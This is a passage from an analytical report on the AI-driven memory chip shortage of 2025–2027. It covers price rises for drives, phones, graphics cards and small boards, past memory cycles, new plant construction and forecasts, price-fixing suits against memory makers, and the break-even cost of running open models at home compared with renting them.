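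People who build their own PCs are also losing a familiar source of memory, because Micron decided in late 2025 to close Crucial, its consumer brand for memory and drives. Micron still makes DRAM, but it has concentrated on higher-priced server memory, and its revenue rose by 65.5% in the second quarter. Other brands still sell memory kits, but they must buy their chips from Micron and its competitors. TrendForce (2026) found that this squeeze on chip supply had pushed up prices for memory modules, and with them the module makers' revenue, by 59% in 2025.

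### Drives

The DRAM shortage spread to NAND flash, even though the two are made on different production lines. In early 2026 some makers converted NAND lines to DRAM because DRAM was more profitable. At the same time, cloud companies bought large numbers of data-centre drives, and makers kept the supply of ordinary PC drives low to keep prices up.

Data-centre drives are the only kind of memory whose price is rising faster in the fourth quarter than in the third, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Buyers have already reserved most of the additional supply. PC brands have responded by putting smaller drives in their mainstream models, which leaves less room for people who want to keep several open models on a laptop. Qwen3.8-27B takes 17 GB, and a 4-bit copy of Ergo would not fit on a 512 GB drive.

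### Phones and consoles

The price of the low-power DRAM used in phones rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the older type used in cheaper phones rose by at least another 70–75%, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). The increase slowed to perhaps 8–13% in the third quarter, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). Together, these increases make phone memory about three and a half times as expensive as it was at the end of 2025.

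Phone companies have raised their prices and cut production. Makers of cheap phones can't easily absorb the higher cost of memory, so they can also save money by installing less of it, which would limit the models their phones could run. The cassava farmers in Mozilla's example need only a small specialised model, but a general chatbot on a cheap phone needs several gigabytes of free memory.

Consoles use similar chips, and memory costs are reducing demand for gaming devices. Sony is reportedly considering delaying the next PlayStation, perhaps partly for this reason.

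### Graphics cards

Graphics memory is the clearest example of how a product's price can rise without strong demand from its usual buyers. In the summer, TrendForce found that notebooks were selling poorly and that one of NVIDIA's professional cards had created less demand for memory than makers expected. Graphics memory still became more expensive because makers had moved production to other kinds of DRAM.

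蘇 (2026) explains in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that GDDR7, the current type of graphics memory, needs the same advanced production lines as server memory, and that makers are phasing out the older GDDR6. Some PC brands are nonetheless considering GDDR6 again to save money. Geerling adds that NVIDIA had stopped supplying memory with its chips, so the companies that build its cards had to find their own.

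The RTX 5090 from the earlier worked example has 32 GB of GDDR7. If the price of that memory followed the average for all DRAM, its cost rose from about $110 to about $490 in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The real figure could be well above or below that, and the price of a card also depends on how many people want it for AI. The card is useful for running models because of its memory, so a maker that cut memory to save money would ruin it for that purpose.

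### Small boards

Raspberry Pi, whose single-board computers are popular with hobbyists and schools, raised its prices in late 2025 and introduced a version of its latest board with only 1 GB of memory. According to Geerling, the smaller the company, the larger the price increase. Libre Computer, a smaller company that makes similar boards, said that one 4 GB memory chip now cost $35, more than all the other parts on one of its boards combined.

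Boards like these run small models for cameras, sensors and home automation. Few people would use one in place of ChatGPT, so they matter less than graphics cards and workstations to the question of concentrated power.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

Some of the factors that moved memory prices before the AI boom still affect them. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cut production in 2023 after a slump, and that October TrendForce expected the cuts to help lift prices by 3–8% in the fourth quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *Q4 DRAM Prices Expected to Rise 3-8%*. But by the end of 2024, TrendForce expected prices to fall again. The cuts may have left the makers with less capacity, but they can't explain a surge that began two years later.

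Tariffs are also a poor explanation. An importer pays a tariff to the government on top of the maker's price, so the tariff would not count toward the makers' revenue, which more than quadrupled in a year. Even a 50% tariff would have raised the price of Geerling's kit from $209 to only about $314. Tariffs could still make memory more expensive in one country than in another, or lead importers to stock up early.

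The retirement of DDR4, the previous standard, is more important. The large makers are phasing out DDR4 and other old types, and demand has moved to smaller Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Winbond. Their new factories are still under construction and won't fill the gap soon, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). The three main Taiwanese suppliers together had about 3% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter.

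Consumer memory, mostly these older types, had been getting more expensive since early 2025, before the main surge. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, since makers always retire old products. But TrendForce describes makers' exit from older memory as accelerating while the large ones move to more profitable server memory, so AI demand has probably brought it forward. The exit matters most for cheap phones, small boards and older PCs. New graphics cards and workstations use current types of memory, so competition from data centres affects them much more directly.

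Some of the demand is also for memory that nobody is using yet. Server processors were scarce in the first half of 2026, so US cloud companies could not assemble servers as fast as they bought DRAM for them, and unused memory built up in their warehouses. They kept buying because they expected a worse shortage in 2027. Lenovo also admitted to stockpiling memory in 2025.

TrendForce also attributes part of the rise in consumer DRAM prices to "disciplined production cuts" by the leading companies. That isn't evidence of price fixing, which Geerling mentions but leaves to others to debate. Each of the three leading companies gains by sending its wafers to the customers who pay the most, whether or not the others do the same. But with only three large sellers, no other company is big enough to win the neglected PC and phone buyers by offering them more memory for less. CXMT, perhaps the best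 candidate, earned more from servers than from phones for the first time in 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026).

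## How long the memory shortage may last

The longer the memory shortage lasts, the more it harms open models. A person who puts off buying a workstation for a year loses little, but a firm that cannot afford one until 2030 has time to build its work around a remote service, as Thompson expects. Past memory shortages have usually ended with a collapse in prices. This one will probably end too, and several forecasters now expect prices to fall in 2028. But prices have risen so far that even a steep fall could leave memory costing several times what it did in mid-2025.

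### Why memory booms turn into slumps

One maker's DRAM does much the same job as another's, so buyers mostly compare prices. Few buyers can do without memory, so a small shortage raises prices a lot, and makers respond by building new plants. A plant usually takes two to three years or more to build, equip and bring up to full output. Because every maker sees the same high prices, the new plants tend to open at about the same time.

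Suppose buyers want 106 units and three makers can together supply 100. Each maker builds a plant that adds 6 units, which would close the gap on its own. Three years later the makers can supply 118 units. If demand has grown to 110, there is a surplus of 8.

The surplus lasts because makers are reluctant to shut down a finished plant. Suppose a gigabyte costs $1 in materials, power and labour, plus $2 for its share of the plant's cost. The maker has already spent the $2, so it does better to sell the gigabyte for $1.50 than to leave the machines idle. Prices can therefore stay below the full cost of production for a year or more.

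Buyers make the swings in the memory market bigger. When they expect a shortage, they buy more than they use and store the rest. Once prices stop rising, they use that stock and order less. Demand can then seem to vanish in a few months, even though people are buying as many phones and servers as before.

### Two earlier cycles

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, publishes yearly sales of all memory chips, mainly DRAM and NAND flash. The table shows these sales alongside SK hynix's reported operating profit.

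| Year | Worldwide memory sales | Change | SK hynix operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $77 billion | | ₩3.3 trillion |
| 2017 | $124 billion | +61% | ₩13.7 trillion |
| 2018 | $158 billion | +27% | ₩20.8 trillion |
| 2019 | $106 billion | −33% | ₩2.7 trillion |
| 2020 | $117 billion | +10% | ₩5.0 trillion |
| 2021 | $154 billion | +31% | ₩12.4 trillion |
| 2022 | $130 billion | −16% | ₩6.8 trillion |
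| 2023 | $92 billion | −29% | −₩7.7 trillion |
| 2024 | $166 billion | +79% | ₩23.5 trillion |

The 2016–18 memory boom came from phones with more memory and from cloud companies filling new data centres. Then the cloud companies paused buying to use up their stocks while memory makers' new capacity was arriving. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 64%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 in July 2019. DRAM revenue fell from about $100 billion in 2018 to a little over $60 billion in 2019.

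The next boom was shorter. PC buying during the pandemic pushed the price of the same chip to $4.10 in 2021. Demand then dropped, and by September 2023 the price had fallen 68% to $1.30. That year Samsung's chip division lost ₩14.9 trillion and Micron lost $5.8 billion. All three big makers cut production, and Micron reduced its capital spending from about $12 billion in fiscal 2022 to $7 billion in fiscal 2023. Lower spending in a slump means fewer new plants a few years later, which contributes to the next shortage.

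Contract prices rose for a little over two years in the first of these booms and for less than a year in the second. If the present boom lasted as long as the first, counting from autumn 2025, it would end around the turn of 2028. Two cycles are too few to support a forecast, and the present boom is much larger. DRAM makers took in $193 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the whole memory industry sold in any full year up to 2024.

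Forecasters have also been bad at predicting when the market will turn. DRAM revenue was only $27 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and contract prices were still falling, according to figures in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. The surge began about half a year later.

### What the makers are building

A lack of money no longer limits the memory makers. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, and to have about $1.3 trillion left in cash after investment. The figure for 2026 alone, about $300 billion, is 65% more than their DRAM businesses generated in the previous decade.

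Construction takes time whatever the budget. The largest projects will mostly start to help in 2028 or later.

| Maker | Project | Cost | When it could add supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | HBM packaging plant at Onyang, South Korea | ₩46 trillion ($34 billion) | June 2028 |
| SK hynix | Four plants at Yongin, South Korea | ₩35.2 trillion ($26 billion) for the second plant | From 2028, with all four complete in 2033 |
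| Micron | First new plant in Idaho | Part of a US programme of more than $250 billion | First wafers in mid-2027, by Micron's plan of December 2025 |
| Micron | New plant in Hiroshima, Japan | | Equipment in the second half of 2028, output in phases afterwards |

Samsung's plant will add less to the memory supply than its price suggests. It will stack and package chips made at other Samsung plants, according to *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026). This could relieve a bottleneck in HBM production, but it won't increase the number of wafers, and if Samsung uses more of them for HBM, fewer could be left for PCs.

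SK hynix is also putting ₩19.1 trillion into a new plant at Cheongju and has moved completion of the whole Yongin site forward from 2045 to 2033, according to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026). Micron spent more than $25 billion in its 2026 financial year, up from about $14 billion the year before. It plans a large increase for 2027, including more than $10 billion for construction. Buildings are the slowest part of adding capacity, so construction spending in 2027 will mostly increase memory supply in 2029 and later. Micron has said its planned New York plant will not supply memory until about 2030.

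These plants will raise total capacity by less than their own output, because makers also close old lines or lose wafer output when they upgrade them. *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity* (Saleem, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that South Korea's memory wafer capacity will grow by under 10% a year, net of these losses. The one-sixth figure in the title comes from an unnamed Taiwanese industry insider and deserves much less weight. Saleem also reports that two further sites in the country's south-west may take a decade to become fully operational.

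NAND makers can add output faster because they can stack more layers of cells on each chip and store more bits in each cell. TrendForce expects them to spend $29.9 billion on equipment and plants in 2027, about 27% more than in 2026, and to increase their output in gigabytes by 25–30%, according to 권 (2026), *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

### The Chinese makers

CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, may affect when the shortage eases more than any single Korean plant does. Goldman Sachs assumes that CXMT's output in gigabytes will grow by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028, 张 reports. That would bring output in 2028 to about 2.7 times its 2025 level.

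CXMT has at most about a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue. If it also makes a tenth of the gigabytes, its growth adds this much to world supply, measured against 2026:

*2027: 10% × 0.36 = 3.6%*

*2028: 13.6% × 0.32 = 4.4%*

Goldman expects a global DRAM shortage of 5.1% in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*. CXMT's extra output is about as large as the shortage, so a one-year delay in that output could keep the market short through 2028. Goldman bases its growth rates on CXMT's own aggressive plans, which U.S. restrictions on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China could slow. Goldman also expects CXMT to start making HBM in 2027, which would take wafers from ordinary memory.

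Buyers outside China would benefit even if they never bought a Chinese chip, because a phone maker in Shenzhen that switches to CXMT leaves more Korean memory for other buyers.

In September 2025, YMTC, China's main NAND maker, set up a company with registered capital of about 20.7 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) to build a third plant in Wuhan. Press reports at the time said it was also considering making DRAM. That would add another seller to a market that three companies dominate, though a newcomer would need years to affect supply much.

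### The forecasts side by side

| Source and date | 2027 | 2028 and after |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, July 2026 | Worse shortage than in 2026 | Shortage lasts through 2028 |
| Micron, November 2026 | Tighter than 2026 | Tighter than 2026 |
| Sigmaintell, September 2026 | Gap between supply and demand narrows significantly | Growth through 2028, possible pullback in 2029 |
| TrendForce, late November 2026, central case | Price rises shrink, prices level off in the second half | Prices fall from the first quarter of 2028 |
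| TrendForce, weaker case | Prices fall from the fourth quarter | Lower prices |
| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | Average price up 32% | Average price down 19% |
| GF Securities, reported in December 2026 | Peak of $16 a gigabyte | $8 a gigabyte |

Chen reports that Samsung's executives gave their forecast on a call with investors. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that SK hynix also predicted in October that the shortage would last for years. Both companies know their own orders better than anyone else does, but they also gain when customers believe them, because a customer who fears a worse shortage in 2027 signs a long-term agreement now, at a high price. Their forecasts are therefore better evidence about orders than about what will happen if customers change their minds.

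In September, Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, was less worried about the shortage than the memory makers were. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, attributes this to growing DRAM capacity and changing patterns of demand. Sigmaintell expected a pullback in 2029 as AI applications evolve and need different hardware.

The warnings of a glut come mostly from investors. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that memory shares stopped rising in July as shareholders began to ask whether record spending on data centres would lead to oversupply. By 23 November Samsung's shares were at their lowest since March. Morgan Stanley warned that new plants would start running from the end of 2027 and squeeze the makers' profits from 2028. Castellano makes the same argument about 2028 and 2029, when capacity from all three big makers arrives and HBM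 growth slows.

Goldman's forecast is in between. Goldman thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, but expects supply to be only 1.2% short of demand in 2028. If it has slightly overestimated demand, there could be a surplus that year.

Goldman expects the shortage to ease in 2028 partly because of weaker demand from PCs and phones. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to run models at home, because part of the relief would come from people who gave up on buying a better machine.

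### Slower price rises are not relief

On 18 November TrendForce forecast how much DRAM prices would rise in each quarter of 2027, as EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports. The ranges were 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Multiplying them gives the price at the end of 2027 compared with the end of 2026:

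*lowest: 1.05 × 1.03 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 1.08*

*highest: 1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.31*

Under TrendForce's forecast, memory would cost 8% to 31% more at the end of 2027 than at the start, after its price roughly quadrupled in 2026. A week later, TrendForce said that prices might be flat in the second half of 2027. If its ranges for the first half still hold, the rise would be 8% to 19%. Even then, a PC maker would pay more for memory in every quarter of 2027 than it paid at the end of 2026.

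Goldman's 32% compares the average price over 2027 with the average over 2026, which makes it look higher. Prices rose throughout 2026, so the year's average is far below its final price. By TrendForce's figures for 2026, even if prices stayed at their December level, the 2027 average would be about 28% higher than the 2026 average. If Goldman and TrendForce are tracking similar kinds of memory, Goldman expects only small rises during 2027.

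The same arithmetic makes the fall in 2028 look modest:

*1.32 × 0.81 = 1.07*

A rise of 32% followed by a fall of 19% leaves the average price in 2028 about 7% above the average in 2026. That is roughly 500 on the index, where the summer of 2025 is 100.

Jeff Pu, an analyst at the Chinese broker GF Securities, is more hopeful. He expects the price to halve in 2028, from $16 to $8 a gigabyte, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*, and in his most extreme case it falls by 75%. Counterpoint's average for the third quarter of 2026 was $15.20, about 4.5 times the level a year earlier, so the earlier price was about $3.40. Even after halving, memory would cost more than twice what it did before the shortage. Only the extreme case, at about $4, would bring prices close to their earlier level.

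### What could be different this time

Many buyers have now signed multi-year contracts with memory makers. Micron has signed 26 agreements with customers, covering $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments. Some of its contracts run into 2030 and 2031. 张 reports that some of the agreements fix a price, some set a range and some leave the price open, and that they require customers to pay even if they don't buy. In earlier slumps, customers could stop ordering almost at once, but many would now lose money by doing so.

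A customer will break an agreement when the saving is larger than the penalty:

*customer leaves if: agreed price − market price > amount forfeited*

Suppose a cloud company has agreed to pay $12 a gigabyte for memory and would forfeit $4 for each gigabyte it refuses. Leaving the contract would save it money only if the market price fell below $8, a third below the agreed price. Goldman did this calculation with actual contract terms and found that ordinary DRAM prices would have to fall 32% to 54% below Goldman's forecast over the next two years before customers had a real incentive to leave.

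A slump as bad as the last two would test most of these contracts. Goldman already expects prices to fall 19% in 2028, so a further drop of 32% to 54% would leave them 45% to 63% below the 2027 average. Prices fell 64% in 2018–19. Goldman thinks, however, that the makers would lose relatively little more if customers did walk away.

The agreements also change who a downturn affects first. Cloud companies that must take their contracted memory can cut only their additional orders. Some Chinese cloud companies have already cut their planned 2027 purchases of server DRAM outside their agreements. North American companies quickly bought most of what they gave up, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). For drives, North American orders were too small to make up for the cuts, which is one reason forecasters expect NAND prices to fall before DRAM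 prices.

HBM makes the shortage harder to fix and could make a slump worse. By mid-2026 makers were earning less per wafer from HBM than from ordinary DRAM, and that may still be true in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest type, to sell for $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 a gigabyte. If a gigabyte of HBM uses as many wafers as three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for about $46 to earn as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM at $15.20 a gigabyte. If it uses as many as two gigabytes, it has to sell for about $30. On these figures, makers have little reason to produce more HBM than they have promised.

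Makers can also switch wafers from HBM back to ordinary memory. In the earlier invented example, HBM used 20 wafers out of 100, and servers, phones and PCs shared 192,000 GB. If HBM orders fell by half, the ten freed wafers would yield 24,000 GB of ordinary DRAM, or 12.5% more. That increase is more than twice Goldman's estimate of the shortfall in 2027. Makers would need some months to convert the lines but no new construction, so a fall in AI spending could end the shortage much sooner than the construction dates suggest.

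### Whether AI spending can keep growing

The forecasts for memory depend on a handful of companies continuing to spend. In August TrendForce estimated that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies would rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would go from 47% to 68%. With spending in 2025 set at 100, these estimates imply:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
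| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

The cloud companies would spend over twice as much on memory in 2027 and about 9% less on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. This is hard to believe, because servers need all of these things and a company that spent two-thirds of its budget on memory would look for ways to use less of it. Morgan Stanley estimates that memory will take somewhat more than half of $1.2 trillion in spending in 2027, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Even that is a very large share.

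Some buyers have started to hesitate. In late November, TrendForce lowered its forecast for 2027, though it still expects DRAM revenue to rise 69% to $1.15 trillion. It says companies across the supply chain are reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. They worry that US policy will slow data centre construction and that Nvidia will change how it finances smaller AI cloud companies, and they are unsure where advanced chips will be allowed to go. GF Securities also cut its 2027 price forecast after orders from China fell, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026).

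권 attributes the Chinese cuts partly to a shortage of GPUs, since a company without accelerators has no use for the accompanying drives. Chip restrictions make it harder for Chinese developers to train open models, but they also free some memory for other buyers. Hardware could therefore become cheaper while there are fewer good models to run on it.

The size of the shortage is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) quotes the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary as saying that Micron can supply only about half of the DRAM its customers request. Goldman estimates a market-wide shortfall of 5.1% in 2027. Both may be right, because customers who expect to receive half of an order have good reason to ask for double. These inflated orders disappear as soon as supply improves, so it is reasonable to fear a sudden turn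 in the market even while memory makers truthfully report that they cannot meet demand.

A slump would probably hurt memory makers less than the last one did. In Goldman's test of a severe fall in prices, Samsung's operating profit in 2028 is 54% below the forecast, but the company still keeps 35% of its revenue as profit. In 2023 heavy losses forced the makers to cut production, which eventually stopped prices from falling. Makers with margins of 35% would be under less pressure to cut production, so prices could fall for longer.

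### The price-fixing allegations

Buyers have some reason to suspect the memory makers, because the industry has fixed prices before. Several DRAM companies admitted to US prosecutors that they had coordinated the prices they charged large computer makers between 1999 and 2002. Samsung paid a fine of $300 million, Hynix (now SK hynix) $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million, and some executives went to prison. The European Commission later found a cartel that ran from 1998 to 2002 and fined its members a total of €331 million. Micron took part but avoided fines by cooperating with the investigators.

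On 25 June 2026 consumers and businesses sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies coordinated their move to HBM and used it as an excuse to cut production of older memory types such as DDR3 and DDR4, according to Saleem. These allegations have not been proven in court.

Buyers made a similar claim in 2018 about the boom at the time. A judge dismissed it, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. The judges reasoned that companies in a market with so few sellers can watch each other and act alike without any agreement, which is legal. The old cartel involved direct contact between competitors about prices. The plaintiffs in the new case will need evidence of such contact, or at least of conduct that makes no sense for a company acting alone.

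The move to AI customers is weak evidence of collusion, since each maker gains from it whatever the others do. Slow construction in South Korea is also weak evidence, though Saleem thinks it will count against the makers, because plants are slow to build with or without a conspiracy. SK hynix has moved up the completion of its largest site by twelve years, and Samsung has moved up its packaging plant by one. A cartel that wanted to keep memory scarce would be unlikely to do this, though the companies could still have coordinated on older memory while competing for AI customers.

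The lawsuit will do little for anyone who needs memory soon. Consumers who bought computers during the old cartel waited more than a decade for their share of a $310 million settlement. Even a quick victory would only compensate people for past purchases, not increase memory production.

### How to tell when the cycle turns

| Figure | Latest | Sign of a turn |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM contract price, per quarter | +10–15% (forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026) | No rise, then a fall |
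| NAND contract price, per quarter | +15–20% (forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026) | The fall of up to 5% that TrendForce expects in early 2027 |
| DRAM makers' stocks | Two to four weeks of supply | Growth for two quarters in a row |
| Share of requested DRAM that Micron can supply | About 50% | A rapid rise, as buyers stop over-ordering |
| Wait for delivery that the server maker HPE reports | Over 40 weeks | A shorter wait |

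Inventories are probably the earliest sign of where memory prices are heading. In November 2025 TrendForce described inventories falling at PC makers, memory-module companies, cloud companies and server makers at the same time, which was a good sign that prices would keep rising. If those buyers have full inventories by mid-2027 and the memory makers' own inventories are growing, prices will probably fall within a few months. TrendForce's weaker case, in which prices fall at the end of 2027, assumes that buyers throughout the supply chain start to run down their inventories.

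The cloud companies' spending plans for 2028 matter more to how long the shortage lasts than anything the memory makers say. The cloud companies will announce most of these plans with their results in late 2027 and early 2028. If the plans show no growth in spending, the memory plants due to open in 2028 will add capacity that is no longer needed.

### Who would benefit first

Home users will probably see cheaper drives first. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and 권 reports that the decline should reach every type of NAND from the second quarter. But a flash chip that cost $100 at the end of 2025 now costs perhaps $330 to $390, so a 5% fall would take off less than $20. GeekRadar warns that prices are falling partly because new laptops have smaller drives, so people who buy those laptops may not benefit at all.

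TrendForce expects prices for every type of DRAM, including DRAM for PCs, to begin falling at about the same time, in the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). Supply to the companies that make retail memory kits may get worse before then. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the imbalance to grow in 2027 as memory makers sign more long-term agreements. In the United States, a 32 GB kit of DDR5 cost about $675 on average in late November, and the price was still rising, according to Pritchard (2026), in *RAM Prices in 2027*. That is about $21 a gigabyte, more than six times what Geerling paid in 2025.

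Retail memory prices could still start falling before contract prices do. Memory makers have to honour their contracts, so any surplus goes first to buyers without one, such as the companies that make memory kits. Those buyers' prices rose the most and could also fall the most. But if large cloud companies keep taking the memory that other buyers give up, as the North American ones did this autumn, the surplus would never reach the shops, and retail memory would be among the last to get cheaper.

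Prices of complete computers will fall after memory prices do, just as they rose later. Graphics memory competes with server memory for production lines, so a card like the RTX 5090 is unlikely to get much cheaper until cloud companies slow their buying. A small firm that wants a workstation for local inference should probably expect high prices throughout 2027, and a firm that waits for 2028 is betting that AI spending will slow or that the new plants will open on time.

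## What running a model at home costs compared with renting

Machines that can run a good open model at home now cost up to 75% more than they used to. But hosts rent out the same models so cheaply that, even at the old prices, buying a machine saved money only if the owner kept it very busy.

### What the machines cost now

Some small desktops, including one from the laptop maker Framework, share one large pool of memory between the processor and the graphics chip, so a model can use almost all of it. Framework's 128 GB version cost $1,999 at launch in 2025, according to TweakTown. Engadget's *Framework increases Desktop prices by up to $460 due to RAM crisis* reports that the price rose to $2,459 in January 2026, and Notebookcheck listed it at $3,449 in July. NVIDIA reportedly raised the price of its DGX Spark by less.

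| Desktop with 128 GB | Earlier price | 2026 price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Desktop | $1,999 | $3,449 (July) | 73% |
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | $1,999 | $3,500 (November) | 75% |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | $3,999 | $4,699 (reported) | 18% |

The GMKtec prices come from Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X2 Power Draw* (2026). GMKtec's newer EVO-X3, which has the same processor and amount of memory, cost $3,800 in September, according to TechRadar's *I ran local LLMs on GMKtec's EVO-X3 mini PC*.

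In *Navigating the volatile silicon market* (2026), Framework's founder, Nirav Patel, records six price rises for the company's desktop between January and June. He says Framework passes on only its suppliers' price increases. Market prices support this, as the 128 GB machine went up by $1,450, or about $11.30 per gigabyte, while Counterpoint's average DRAM price rose by about $11.80 per gigabyte in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

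The price rises hit AI users harder than other buyers. In January Framework added $460 to the price of its 128 GB desktop but only $40 to the 32 GB and 64 GB versions, because the largest memory chips had risen most in price. These desktops use the same low-power DRAM as NVIDIA's data-centre racks, and Patel says one rack holds 17 TB of it, enough for about 130 of the 128 GB desktops. In May, large business orders used up the last of the memory Framework had bought cheaply.

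Machines with more memory cost even more. Framework opened orders in September for a 192 GB desktop priced at €7,800 (MPAK, 2026, *Объём 4,5 литра, кулер Noctua и «шашечки»*). Apple has reportedly dropped the 512 GB Mac Studio, which could have held a model as large as Muse Spark Open on its own.

### The break-even point

The break-even point is the amount of use at which buying a machine becomes cheaper than renting:

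*tokens to break even = price of the machine ÷ (rental price per token − electricity per token)*

Take a DGX Spark at $4,699 and a host that charges $0.50 per million tokens. That is a realistic price for a model of about 30 billion parameters. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, list $0.52 for Qwen3-32B in May. Leaving out electricity:

*$4,699 ÷ $0.50 per million = 9.4 billion tokens*

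At 20 tokens a second, about the Spark's ceiling for Qwen3.8-27B, that would take 15 years of non-stop output.

Electricity makes the machine take even longer to pay for itself. Voltgrid News reports that the processor in Framework's desktop averaged 105 watts in a recent review, so 100 watts is a reasonable, slightly low estimate for this kind of machine. At 20 tokens a second, generating a million tokens takes 14 hours and 1.4 kilowatt-hours. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) gives an average US commercial rate of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, so those tokens cost $0.17 in electricity. The owner therefore saves only $0.33 per million tokens compared with renting, and must generate 14.1 billion tokens to recover the price of the machine, which would take 22 years of continuous use. At the paper's rate of $0.40 for Germany and Italy, a million tokens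 cost $0.56 in electricity, which is more than renting, so the machine never pays for itself.

All of this assumes that the machine never stops. Someone who uses it for an hour a day would need more than 500 years.

### What shortens the wait

In the example, one person waits for one answer at a time, which is the most expensive way to use a machine. In the earlier example of a 32-billion-parameter model, running ten requests at once raised total output nearly fivefold. If the Spark produced 100 tokens a second this way, the electricity per token would fall by four-fifths, and the machine would pay for itself in about three years.

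A host also charges for the tokens a model reads, and a machine reads much faster than it writes because it has the whole prompt from the start and can process many tokens in each pass through the weights. Suppose the host charges $0.15 per million tokens read and the Spark reads 300 tokens a second. A job that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 then takes 83 seconds, saves $0.002 in host charges and uses $0.0003 of electricity. The time the Spark takes to pay for itself falls from 22 years to about seven. Hosts often charge less for text they have already processed, so the saving is smaller for an agent that sends the same files repeatedly.

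Running a faster mixture-of-experts model at home helps less than one might expect, because such models are also cheaper to rent. Framework (2025) reported that one ran on its desktop at about 40 tokens a second, or 48 on Linux. Wani and colleagues list a rental price of $0.30 per million tokens for Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google. At that price and 40 tokens a second, the Spark would still need 17 years to pay for itself.

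The comparison depends heavily on the rental price. In the same list, Qwen3.6-27B rents for $3.60 per million tokens, seven times as much as the slightly larger Qwen3-32B.

| A $4,699 machine, running non-stop | Tokens written to break even | Years |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, rental price $0.50 | 14.1 billion | 22 |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 40 tokens/s, rental price $0.30 | 21.7 billion | 17 |
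| Ten tokens read for each one written | 2.7 billion | 7 |
| Ten requests at once, 100 tokens/s in total | 10.1 billion | 3 |
| One request at a time, rental price $3.60 | 1.4 billion | 2 |

### Studies that compare with closed models

Most published estimates make buying look much better than this, mainly because they compare running an open model on the buyer's own machine with renting a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The buyer could rent the open model too, so this comparison mixes the saving from owning a machine with the saving from choosing a cheaper model.

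Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compared the cost of running nine open models with the cost of using services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted graphics cards and electricity but not staff or maintenance, and assumed that a firm keeps its cards fully busy during working hours. The break-even time ranged from 0.3 months, for a 32-billion-parameter model on a $2,000 RTX 5090 compared with Claude 4 Opus, to 69.3 months, for Kimi K2 on $240,000 of hardware compared with GPT-5.

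Pan and colleagues' best results are the least reliable. The 32-billion-parameter model breaks even against GPT-5 in 2.3 months, but only if the firm produces 127 million tokens a month. They recommend such models to small firms that use less than 10 million tokens a month, but at 10 million their formula gives a break-even time of about 29 months. They also assume that the model generates two tokens for each token of input, though most business uses involve far more input than output. Closed services charge much more for output, so this assumption inflates the saving.

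Comparing the card with a rented open model instead of GPT-5 changes the result even more. At Wani and colleagues' price of $0.52 for a model of the same size, the card takes 39 months to pay for itself if it is in constant use. For the firm that uses 10 million tokens a month, it takes about 42 years.

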